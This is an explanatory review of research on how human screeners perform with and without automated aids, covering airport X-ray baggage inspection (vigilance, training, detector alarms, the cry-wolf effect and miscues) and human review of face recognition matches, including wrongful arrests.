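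Eye tracking has produced mixed results on why people miss second targets. In a chest X-ray study reviewed in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, readers had looked at nearly all the second targets they missed, and in 58% of these misses they had looked for some time. But when Cain and colleagues had non-experts search for faint letters, search errors were the largest group of these misses, at 38%. They attributed another 24% to the first target, which they thought was still occupying working memory. The cause seems to depend on the task, so we can't infer much about baggage screening from either result.

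At a checkpoint, a screener who spots a bottle but misses the gun under it will still send the bag to be searched. The gun gets through only if the colleague who searches the bag takes out the bottle and stops looking. A mark on the image pointing to the bottle could make that more likely.

### Does detection fade after 20 minutes?

European rules require a break from the screen after 20 minutes, while US officers have worked for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions, according to Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*. Neither limit seems to come from research on baggage screening. Speed and colleagues could not establish the origin of the US limit. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites an airport security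 expert who thinks the European limit probably derives from laboratory studies of vigilance.

Vigilance studies used a different kind of task from bag screening. In Mackworth's experiments, radar operators watched a hand move around a dial and reported its rare double jumps. They started to miss more of them after 10 to 15 minutes. In later vigilance experiments, the signal typically lasted a second and a half at most, so a moment's distraction could make someone miss it. A bag stays on the screen until the screener decides, and the screener can stop the belt or run it backwards.

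Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour, on two occasions. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. In both groups, the ability to tell threats from harmless bags, measured by d_a, did not decline and improved slightly after the first 20 minutes. The breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. The screeners' criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed to call a bag a threat, did change over time. In the test with fewer threats, false alarms fell after the first 20 minutes, although the screeners had known from the start how many threats to expect. Apparently they adjusted only after experiencing how rare the threats were.

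One image in eight contained a threat even in that version of the test, so Buser and colleagues also ran a four-month study at a working airport. In a remote screening room, 22 screeners inspected real bags for up to 60 minutes at a time and could stop earlier if they felt tired. Sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The screeners' hit rate for projected threat images fell over time only when they were working through many images per minute. It held steady at low or average speeds, which covered 85% of the images. Over time, screeners also rejected a slightly smaller share of bags and decided a little faster, which looks more like a change in their criterion for rejecting a bag than a decline in their ability to see threats.

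An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser summarises, found much the same in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by 2 percentage points, and only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, hits and false alarms both declined over four hours. They found no loss of ability, but their measure, A′, could have hidden a loss because, like d′, it tends to rise as people flag less. Speed and colleagues report that other, non-public studies of US officers had conflicting results.

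The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that screeners stop seeing threats after 20 minutes. Buser suggests that 30 to 40 minutes would suit most screeners, which matches their own reports that they found it hard to continue after 39 minutes on average. But they worked in a quiet room and could stop when they liked. A fixed 40-minute session at a noisy lane might go worse, and the field study can't rule out small losses because it averaged only about five projected threats per session. The hit rate also did fall with time at busy lanes. A rule that accounted for the number of images per minute would fit these results better than a single time limit.

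Which screener is looking also seems to matter more than how long they have been looking. In the field study, differences between individual screeners accounted for about 10% of the variation in hits, while session time, workload, time of day and the date together accounted for less than 2%.

### What training changes

Practice improves recognition much more than search. McCarley's participants completed four sessions of 300 images each, with the same set of knives throughout. They missed 29% of the knives in the first session and 20% in the last. Out of every 100 knives, the number they looked at but failed to recognise fell from about 16 to 8, while the number they missed without looking at them hardly changed, from about 13 to 12. Practice mostly made their search faster. Their eyes reached the knife sooner but no more often, and they cleared harmless bags in 2.1 seconds, down from 3.9.

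Misses rose from 20% to 24% when McCarley and colleagues introduced knives of a different shape, which reversed some of the gain but left misses below their starting level. Professional screeners have the same weakness to a greater degree. In the first experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, they caught 79% of the prohibited items they knew from their training system but only 58% of new ones. They looked at the new items just as often, so they must have failed to recognise them. The new items may have been harder to recognise, as one was an unusual combat knife, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a training library needs regular additions.

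According to Donnelly and colleagues, training helps most with homemade bombs, probably because few people know what one looks like in an X-ray image. Because no one knows what the next bomb will look like, some researchers have tried teaching people to recognise harmless items instead. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021), novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, and could then search simulated baggage effectively by treating anything else as suspect. It is unclear whether this training would further help screeners who already know what thousands of ordinary bags look like.

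Training does little to reduce the misses caused by rarity. Experienced people also show the low-prevalence effect, and Donnelly and colleagues think that showing people where they have and haven't looked is unlikely to help. An instruction can shift the criterion directly. Sterchi and colleagues told screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten of the 31 screeners hardly changed what they did. Among those who followed the instruction, the hit rate rose from 79% to 90% for familiar items and from 58% to 71% for new ones. False alarms rose from 9% to 25%, which would mean about 160,000 extra searches per million bags, and the average time to clear a harmless bag rose from 7 seconds to 11.

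## How does a machine's alarm change what a screener finds?

A detector's red frame can point a screener to a spot they would otherwise have skipped, and it gives them a reason to take an ambiguous shape more seriously. But screeners learn to dismiss alarms that are usually wrong, a frame around a harmless object can distract them from a knife nearby, and a bag without a frame can look safer than it is. Whether the machine helps screeners depends largely on how often it raises false alarms and how well they can find threats without it.

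### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms start to ignore correct ones too, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In 2020 Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger published a test of this effect in which 122 airport screeners searched simulated cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive lacks the battery, detonator and wires that make a bomb recognisable, and often looks like any other lump of organic material. CASRA, a research centre in Zurich that also supplies training software for screeners, describes the test in detail in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). Schwaninger chairs CASRA and co-wrote all the airport studies described below, so they are not fully independent of one another.

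Each screener worked with one of three simulated detectors, except those in a comparison group, who had none. The first detector resembled machines then in use. The second needed more evidence before it raised an alarm. The third imitated a scheme in which an airport switches on the first detector for only a quarter of bags, chosen according to the risk of the passenger and the flight.

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Alarms that were correct | Alarms that screeners followed |
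|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines in use | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 30% | 32% |

With the 86% detector, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so the screener and detector together caught fewer of these explosives than the detector flagged by itself. Screeners did better with complete bombs, finding 79–88% of them whichever detector they had, even the one that flagged only 21%.

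Screeners also dismissed most of the false alarms. They sent a similar share of harmless bags to the search table whichever of the three detectors they used, and only slightly more than the group without a detector. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

The last two columns of the table nearly match. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, explains this as probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is correct. That would be a bad strategy for a screener who could not tell correct alarms from false ones, since following 30% of alarms at random catches only 30% of the flagged explosives. But when 30% of alarms are correct, a perfect screener, who followed every correct alarm and no false one, would also follow 30% of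 alarms. Compliance, the share of alarms a person follows, is therefore a poor measure of performance unless we also know which alarms the person followed. The dismissed alarms on bare explosives are better evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

### Why checkpoints may be worse

The table's figures imply that about 8–9% of the images in this experiment contained an explosive. According to CASRA, only 1–2% of the images screeners see at work contain simulated explosives from covert tests and threat image projection. At that rate, if the detectors performed as they did in the experiment, the 86% detector's alarms would be correct 4–8% of the time and the 60% detector's 11–20% of the time. If we count only real bombs, at ten per million bags, about one in 23,000 alarms from the first detector would be correct, and about one in 8,000 from the second.

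A screener who matched compliance to these rates would dismiss nearly every alarm. Nobody has shown that screeners do this at work. The experiment tested only two predictive values, 0.3 and 0.5, and even then screeners used what they saw in the image as well as the alarm's track record. But bare explosives give them little to see, so they must rely mainly on the track record.

A screener who dismisses such an alarm can even be judging the evidence reasonably. An alarm multiplies the odds that a bag contains a bomb by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the 86% detector, that ratio is 4.3, which raises the odds from ten in a million to 43 in a million. The bag is still almost certainly harmless, and the reason to search it is that missing a bomb would be terrible.

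The absence of an alarm also changes the odds that a bag contains a bomb, multiplying them by the share of bombs that the detector misses, divided by the share of harmless bags that it leaves unflagged. The odds fall to about a sixth of what they were with the 86% detector, but only to about two fifths with the 60% detector. When a detector raises fewer alarms because it requires more evidence, each alarm is stronger evidence of a bomb, but screeners have more reason to inspect the bags it does not flag.

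### Threats that screeners cannot check for themselves

An alarm is most useful when the threat is hard to see, but a screener who cannot see the threat cannot tell whether the alarm is correct. In a 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 98 professionals looked for bombs, guns and knives built into electronic devices. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images. Screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms when the devices lay in separate trays and 54% when the devices stayed in the bag among other objects.

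Screeners dismissed 87% and 92% of the false alarms in the same two conditions, so they could tell many of them from correct ones. But they rejected only about half of the bombs in trays and about 40% of those in bags, although the detector flagged 75%. Screeners with the detector caught a larger share of bombs than an unaided group only when the devices were in trays, as the unaided group's were.

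Harder images also made screeners more likely to go along with the detector when it raised no alarm. Huegli and colleagues call this reliance, whereas compliance means going along with an alarm. Reliance explains why screeners missed more of the unflagged bombs in bags than in trays. The researchers consider it rational to a degree, because most images without an alarm contained no bomb.

### Miscues

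In the 2022 experiment, no image with a gun or knife had a red frame. Real detectors look for explosives and may frame a harmless object in a bag that also holds a knife. Such an alarm is a miscue because it directs the screener to the wrong place.

Huegli and colleagues tested miscues in 2025 with 112 professional screeners from one airport. They excluded seven with unusually low detection rates and six with incomplete data, leaving 99. Each screener inspected 534 images, of which 12% contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife. The simulated detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, so every screener saw 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones. The screeners were split into three groups that differed only in where the wrong alarms fell. In one group they were all on harmless bags, in another they were all miscues in bags with a gun or knife, and in the third they were half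 and half.

A detector for one kind of threat made another kind harder to find when its alarms included miscues. Screeners found knives most often in the group with no miscues and less often in both other groups, with a spread of about 8 percentage points. Guns are larger and vary less in shape, and gun detection fell less, although the mixed group still found fewer guns than the group without miscues. Bomb detection stayed at 90–93%, and the miscues did not measurably change how long screeners took.

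Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may end the search early, as finding a water bottle can. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people mainly inspected the areas the software had marked. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students who looked for knives in black-and-white images missed most of the targets when the cue was in the wrong place. The professionals in 2025 did much better. Colour may have made the weapons stand out, but the professionals also had far more training.

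A miscue probably lowers detection in the image where it appears by more than the 8-point average. In the group where every wrong alarm was a miscue, half of the knife images had a frame away from the knife, and in the mixed group only a quarter did. If the loss occurred only in those images, it was two to four times the average. But miscues would be less common at a checkpoint. If a detector wrongly flags 7% of bags regardless of what else they contain, 7% of bags with a knife will have a miscue. Even a 30-point loss on those bags would lower overall knife detection by only about 2 points. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm in real screening because threats are rarer there, which could offset part of this difference.

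### Were the screeners complacent?

A complacent user accepts what a machine indicates without checking it. Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners did not do this in 2025. The screeners followed correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. They followed wrong alarms least often when every wrong alarm was a miscue, meaning that it framed the wrong part of a bag that held a weapon. Apparently they had learned to look for the weapon elsewhere in the bag. When a wrong alarm could mean either a harmless bag or a hidden weapon, they had no such rule to learn. Huegli and colleagues also doubt that anyone could become complacent about a detector when only 48 of its 80 alarms are correct.

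The detector flagged 75% of the bombs, and screeners found at least 90%. Even if they found every bomb it flagged, they must also have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. In 2022, screeners found only 18–40% of the bombs the detector missed. The bombs probably explain the difference, since those in 2022 were inside electronic devices that concealed their wires and detonators.

But the argument works better for alarms than for unflagged bags. Frequent false alarms discourage screeners from accepting every frame, but they give no warning about bags the detector doesn't flag. Screeners can doubt alarms and still trust unflagged bags too much, as they did in 2022.

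In their paper, Huegli and colleagues advise searching every flagged bag but continuing to inspect the images. In CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025), two of them instead recommend instructing screeners to look at the whole image whenever there is an alarm, and buying CT detectors, which raise fewer false alarms. Even if every flagged bag is searched, screeners still need to look at the whole image, because a searcher who only swabs the bag for traces of explosive will not find a knife.

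### Graded alarms and better machines

A detector could also grade its alarms by confidence, as "danger" or "warning". In theory this can only help, because a user can always ignore the grades and treat both as a simple alarm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested the idea with graduate students at a simulated subway checkpoint. The students had nine seconds per image to look for guns, knives, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images.

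The simple alarm showed "danger" or "safe". The graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. In a third format, the system hid the images it judged safe, and the student checked only the rest. Zhou calls this an automated decision. Smiths Detection (2026) markets the same arrangement as "alarm-only screening", and airports call it image on alarm. Each student used all three formats with a machine that was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of cases.

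| Machine's accuracy | Machine alone (d′) | Student with simple alarm (d′, approximate) | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 11% |

The person added less as the machine improved. But the 70% gain was measured against a weak machine, not against an unaided person. Zhou estimates that most of the students would have had a d′ of about 2 without help, although the experiment had no unaided condition. If so, students with the weakest machine did no better than they would have alone, and perhaps slightly worse.

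With the graded alarm, the 90% machine and the student together had an average d′ of 1.87, well below the 2.56 of the machine alone. The two alarm formats differed significantly only at this accuracy level. Zhou thinks the extra messages confused students and gave them more chances to overrule a machine that was usually right. For every 100 images, the 90% machine was expected to show "warning" seven times, three times for a real target and four times for a harmless bag. It would show "possible safe" nine times, twice with a target present. A student who doubted all 16 messages could easily reject correct advice and guess wrong.

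These results come from 18 students, six at each accuracy level, so a few confused people could have produced the drop with the graded alarm. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the machine, which makes people's contribution look larger. The results justify testing graded alarms before installing them, but they don't show whether the alarms harm professionals' performance. They also don't show whether hiding "safe" images works, because Zhou left that format out of the accuracy analysis and compared only how much students trusted it.

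### Who benefits from the machine

Less experienced screeners gain the most from the alarm. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job got substantially better at finding both.

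Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, found the same pattern with an aid that looked for guns and knives. They compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Half of each group had the aid, and half of the images contained a target. The students' d′ was 1.15 without the aid and 1.49 with it, still far below the screeners' 2.29 without the aid and 2.33 with it.

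The screeners followed 76% of the aid's alarms and the students only 58%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the professionals used the aid to confirm their own judgement, whereas the students used it as a guide. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the screeners judged the bags well on their own. "Not OK" was the correct response to roughly three quarters of the alarms, so someone who judged well would give that response about that often even if they ignored the aid. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid kept it switched off.

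### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Screeners' ratings of their trust in a machine poorly predict how they use it. In the 2019 experiment, the screeners' ratings had almost no correlation with how many alarms they followed (−0.06, though with only 12 people). Among the students the correlation was 0.56. In 2022 Huegli and colleagues found no significant link between professionals' trust ratings and either their compliance or their reliance. In 2025 the average rating was about 3 on a seven-point scale in every group, though the groups responded differently to wrong alarms. An airport that surveyed its staff about their trust in a new detector would learn little about how many correct alarms they dismiss.

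*Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, tested whether people judge a machine's alarms better when they know why it fails. In the experiment, 120 psychology students looked for guns and knives with the help of a machine that was correct 72% or 91% of the time. Half of the students read a short explanation that the software may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike. The explanation did not improve their d′. Students who read it took 1.59 seconds to report a target, compared with 1.37 seconds for those who did not. With the less reliable machine, they also took about a second longer to clear a harmless bag.

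The explanation was brief and contained no worked examples, so interactive training might work better. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that telling screeners to "inspect the whole image" will solve the problem of miscues. Some of the screeners Sterchi and colleagues tested hardly responded even to a direct instruction.

Chavaillaz and colleagues also varied what the false alarms looked like. Some students saw frames around objects that resembled weapons, such as a roller support that could pass for a gun, while others saw frames around objects that did not, such as a plastic box. The first group accepted more false alarms, so their d′ was lower, at 2.14 compared with 2.57. As a detector improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving those that also convince people. Fewer false alarms would still save work, but the remaining ones might be harder to dismiss.

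The students underestimated the reliability of both machines, by about 10 percentage points for the less reliable one and about 20 for the better one. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that failures are more noticeable when they are rare. Trust ratings did not differ between the two machines, although students followed 82% of the better machine's alarms and 67% of the other's.

### Should a screener be able to dismiss an alarm?

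For explosives in cabin bags, the automated decision, in which every flagged bag is searched, mostly worked best in these experiments. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues compared it directly with on-screen resolution and with no detector. The automated decision gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms, which they considered acceptable in operation.

If every alarm in the 2022 experiment had led to a search, and screeners had treated unflagged images exactly as they did, the share of bombs sent to the search table would have risen from about half to 85% for bombs in trays, and from about 40% to 80% for bombs in bags. Searching after each false alarm that screeners dismissed would have added about 80,000 searches per million harmless bags.

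Whether a checkpoint can search every bag that sets off an alarm depends on the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a lane screens 300 bags an hour and each search takes two minutes. At a rate of 20%, false alarms alone lead to 60 searches, or two hours of work for every hour of screening. At 5%, they lead to 15 searches, or half an hour of work. CASRA considers 20% impractical but cites computer simulations in which checkpoints could resolve alarms on 5% of bags without extra staff. In 2021, airports and manufacturers expected the false alarm rate of CT detectors to fall below 5%.

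CASRA's own rule is that screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag to a search if fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct. This covers practically all detectors, even good ones. If a detector catches 80% of explosives and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags, half of its alarms would be correct only if about 6% of bags contained an explosive. Even counting tests, the share is 1–2%. The advantage of automating the decision, rather than relying on instructions, is that a hurried screener can't skip it.

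These numbers understate the case for on-screen resolution. The experiments counted a bomb as caught once the bag went to the search table, but the searcher must still find it. A searcher who gets every flagged bag will see many false alarms, so the cry-wolf effect could move from the screen to the table. This is less likely with a chemical test for traces of explosive than with a search by eye, but none of these experiments measured it.

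The cabin-bag experiments also used flat images, and screeners may judge alarms better in three dimensions. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) describes a test with 51 hold-baggage screeners, who normally see only bags that the machine has flagged. Half of the 256 images contained a bomb. Some screeners saw each bag from two fixed angles, while others could rotate the image and view it in slices, at the same image quality. Those with 3D images found substantially more bombs without significantly more false alarms, even though none had used 3D images at work before. They took longer mainly on cluttered harmless bags. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) suggest in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that a fixed procedure for resolving alarms on the screen might raise d′ further.

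But CT also strengthens the case for the automated decision, because fewer false alarms mean fewer searches. If a detector flags no more than about 5% of harmless bags, there is little reason to let a screener overrule it on explosives. With an older machine that flags 20%, an airport may have to let screeners overrule it, and should then expect them to dismiss many correct alarms on the explosives that are hardest to recognise.

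The case is weaker for software that detects guns and knives. Screeners can recognise most guns for themselves, so they are less likely to dismiss a correct alarm. The greater danger may be that they overlook weapons the software did not flag. The aid in the 2019 experiment never missed a gun or knife, so the results can't show how often screeners would overlook one that the software missed.

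## Can people catch the mistakes of face recognition?

Untrained people can spot most of face recognition software's false matches if they judge the photographs without seeing the software's answer. They also reject many correct matches, and seeing the software's answer tends to bias their judgment towards it.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 73% of volunteers asked whether they trusted themselves to identify a person said yes, compared with 56% of those asked about a computer. Their confidence probably comes from experience with familiar faces, which are easy to recognise. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person misjudges 20–30% of the pairs of strangers' faces in standard matching tests, and that experienced professionals are often no better.

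### Scores and thresholds

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how alike two templates are. The result is a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set in advance, the software reports a match. The threshold does the same job as a screener's criterion, and it determines two error rates:

false match rate = P(score ≥ threshold, given two different people)

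false non-match rate = P(score < threshold, given the same person)

Raising the similarity score that a face recognition system requires for a match lowers its false match rate, which is how often it matches photographs of different people. It also raises the false non-match rate, which is how often the system fails to match photographs of the same person. The best current systems can keep the false non-match rate below 1% while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people, at least on good photographs.

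In verification, the software compares a traveller with one claimed identity, usually the photograph in a passport. In identification, it compares one photograph with everyone on a list, such as a police database. If the list has N people and the person in the photograph isn't among them, the search should give about N × (false match rate) false matches, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

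With a false match rate of one in 10,000, searching a list of 1,000 faces gives at least one false match about 10% of the time. Searching a list of a million gives about 100 false matches. Searches of long lists therefore need much stricter thresholds than passport checks.

### How many false matches do reviewers accept?

In October 2026, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested how well people catch false matches at different thresholds (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers*). They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and sorted each algorithm's false matches into three security settings by similarity score. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each setting and added each algorithm's three lowest-scoring true matches.

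The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm in random order, without a time limit, and rated them on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. The reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided. Edakoth and colleagues counted "not sure" as "different", so some of the errors counted as caught were ones where the reviewer was unsure.

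| Security setting | False match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| Highest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Detection therefore fell from about 91% at the lowest setting to 79% at the highest, while the share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates "dropped by more than half", but that does not fit their data.

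The algorithms had similar error rates, but some made mistakes that were harder to catch. Based on the d′ and criterion values at the highest setting, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should test how well people can review an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. That seems sensible, but each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each pair, so we know fairly precisely how hard those pairs were, but not how hard the algorithm's other errors would be. One unusually convincing pair could explain much of the difference between algorithms.

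### Why stricter settings leave harder errors

At a loose threshold, the software matches many pairs of faces that a person can easily tell apart. Raising the threshold removes the less similar pairs first and leaves the lookalikes. A better algorithm has much the same effect, because it can run at a stricter threshold without rejecting more genuine travellers. Fewer false matches remain, but a larger share of them also look correct to people.

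People miss the software's mistakes only to the extent that they and the software agree about which faces are alike. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared people's similarity ratings with an algorithm's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for pairs showing the same person and 0.43 for pairs showing different people, though the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 16 pairs. This level of agreement leaves room for people to catch some errors, as they did even at the highest setting.

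A stricter threshold still lets fewer false matches through the whole system. In a million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these would accept about 90. A rate of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept about two. The reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches at the stricter threshold, but far fewer reach them.

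Real impostors may do better than these figures suggest, since they can choose a document whose owner resembles them. Mueller and colleagues mention a British schoolgirl who left Heathrow in 2015 on her older sister's passport. Searches of very large databases may also produce closer lookalikes than any in the experiment, which included no false matches from thresholds stricter than one in a million.

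### The cost of rejecting true matches

Reviewers in the 2026 study accepted only 67% of the true matches. Suppose the software reports 1,000 matches, of which 10 are false, and reviewers perform as they did at the highest setting. They would catch about 8 of the 10 false matches but also reject about 327 of the 990 true ones, so only about one rejection in 42 would be correct. At a border, the other 41 people would face questions or a second check after being wrongly rejected.

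Reviewers at a real checkpoint should do better than this, because Edakoth and colleagues deliberately tested hard cases. They chose the false matches that the software rated most alike within each setting and the true matches it rated least alike. The 67% comes from only six different pairs, because the algorithms often had the same weakest true matches. Three quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

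When false matches are rare, people are likely to make the opposite mistake and accept them, which is the low-prevalence effect again. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. If the reviewers in the example kept a d′ of 1.24 but said "same" more readily, so that they accepted 95% of the true matches, they would wrongly reject only about 50 people but catch only three or four of the ten false matches.

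The photographs also made the reviewers' task easier. Everyone in them faced the camera with a neutral expression in even light, whereas police often start with a frame from a security camera.

### When reviewers see the software's answer

Most real reviewers know that the software has reported a match. Howard and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge by printing "same person" or "different people" next to each pair of faces. Half of the labels were wrong, so the volunteers had no good reason to follow them. They wrongly accepted 25% of the mismatched pairs labelled "same", 17% of those labelled "different" and 19% of those without a label. The labels did not reliably change how well volunteers could tell matched from mismatched pairs (d′), but they did change how readily volunteers judged a pair to be the same person (the criterion). This shift was equally large whether volunteers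 thought the labels came from a computer or from another person.

The effect can be much larger when the labels are usually right. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 labelled pairs of faces, of which 15 were mismatches. Of the labels, 60% were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". Students told to check each pair carefully caught 70% of the mismatches when the label was "different", 69% when it was "unresolved" and 48% when it was "same". Students told to ignore the labels were still influenced by them, but less.

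In a final experiment, Fysh and Bindemann gave students two rounds with only correct labels, then introduced some wrong ones in the third. In that round, the students detected mismatches 39 percentage points less often when the label was wrong than when it was correct. Each of the 30 students saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Being told that an AI is accurate can have a similar effect. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found that people caught fewer of an AI's errors when they believed it was 95% accurate than when they believed the same AI was 70% accurate. The software also has more influence when the images are harder to judge, as *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found with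 masked faces.

People can still be more accurate with the software than without it. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people first judged each pair alone and then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have reached 92.3% by following the system every time, so they must have overruled many correct answers. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by a third to a half. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so people who had doubts could not look again.

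### Would a first judgement help?

One possible remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the software's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people judge each pair of photographs without the AI, then showed them its answer only if it disagreed with theirs, with the photographs still on the screen. People's final accuracy was 93.17%, slightly better than the AI's 92.5% but not significantly better than when they saw the AI's answer from the start.

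The arrangement was worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the reviewer's purpose. People left an AI error uncorrected in 2.82% of all trials, compared with 2.12% when they saw the AI's answer at once. Since the AI was wrong in 7.5% of trials, people missed about 38% of its errors with the delayed answer and 28% with the immediate one. Most of the errors missed with the delayed answer were on pairs where the person had independently made the same mistake. The system treated the agreement as confirmation and did not prompt them to look again.

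Showing the similarity score may help in a different way. Mueller and colleagues showed people pairs of faces, 10% of which were mismatches, along with either an algorithm's similarity score or only its verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were about equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict were more likely to answer "match". People who saw scores trusted the algorithm less when a score was near the threshold. A third group, who had no algorithm, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group, so the scores may have counteracted a bias caused by the rarity of mismatches, while the verdicts did not.

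In one experiment, the algorithm made no errors on the faces tested, and participants knew it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, yet none of them reached 100% accuracy with its help. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* also found that the average person working with an algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone, though a relatively skilled subgroup did better with the algorithm than they or the algorithm did alone.

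### Trained examiners

Forensic face examiners compare photographs for police investigations and identity-fraud cases. They compare individual features, such as the shape of an ear, instead of relying on an overall impression. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports an international test with 20 difficult comparisons. Accuracy is measured as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that someone rates a random matching pair as more alike than a random mismatched pair. Guessing gives 50%.

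| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained people and police without face-matching experience | 76.2% |
| Open-source algorithms | 87.6% |
| "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability | 88.0% |
| Individual forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as teams | 97.4% |

The examiners also made safer mistakes. Super-recognisers sometimes said with high confidence that two different people were the same person, but the examiners never did. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" in nearly 10% of cases.

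But the examiners took an average of 8.7 hours over the 20 comparisons, or 26 minutes each. In another test that Towler and colleagues describe, examiners were no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. Such training is therefore little help to an officer with a queue of travellers, but it could help a detective, who has time.

Checking a list of faces returned by software is difficult even for experts, because the software selects faces that look like the person being searched for. In a test modelled on passport offices, reviewers had to decide whether any of the faces on such a list was the applicant. Examiners were right 69% of the time and students 46%.

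Examiners can also contribute without reviewing the software's answer. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged people's ratings with an algorithm's scores after each had judged the same pairs of faces independently. The algorithm's accuracy was 94.7% on the measure Towler and colleagues used, and the average generally beat it if the person's own accuracy was no more than about 9 points lower. With less accurate people, averaging usually made the result worse.

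### Wrongful arrests

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. Detectives ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, as a match. A detective then compared Lipps's photographs with the suspect, according to Tom's Hardware, and the police treated Lipps as their main suspect. She spent more than five months in jail. Bank records showed she had been over 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes.

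The detective's comparison was a weak human check because the software had searched for the face most like the suspect's, which made a strong resemblance likely even if Lipps was innocent. Fargo's interim police chief later told A&E Crime + Investigation that the "initial investigation could have been more complete", and the department adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

By June 2026, face recognition had been linked to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. We can't calculate from this number how often reviewers fail, because nobody has counted the false matches that detectives correctly discarded.

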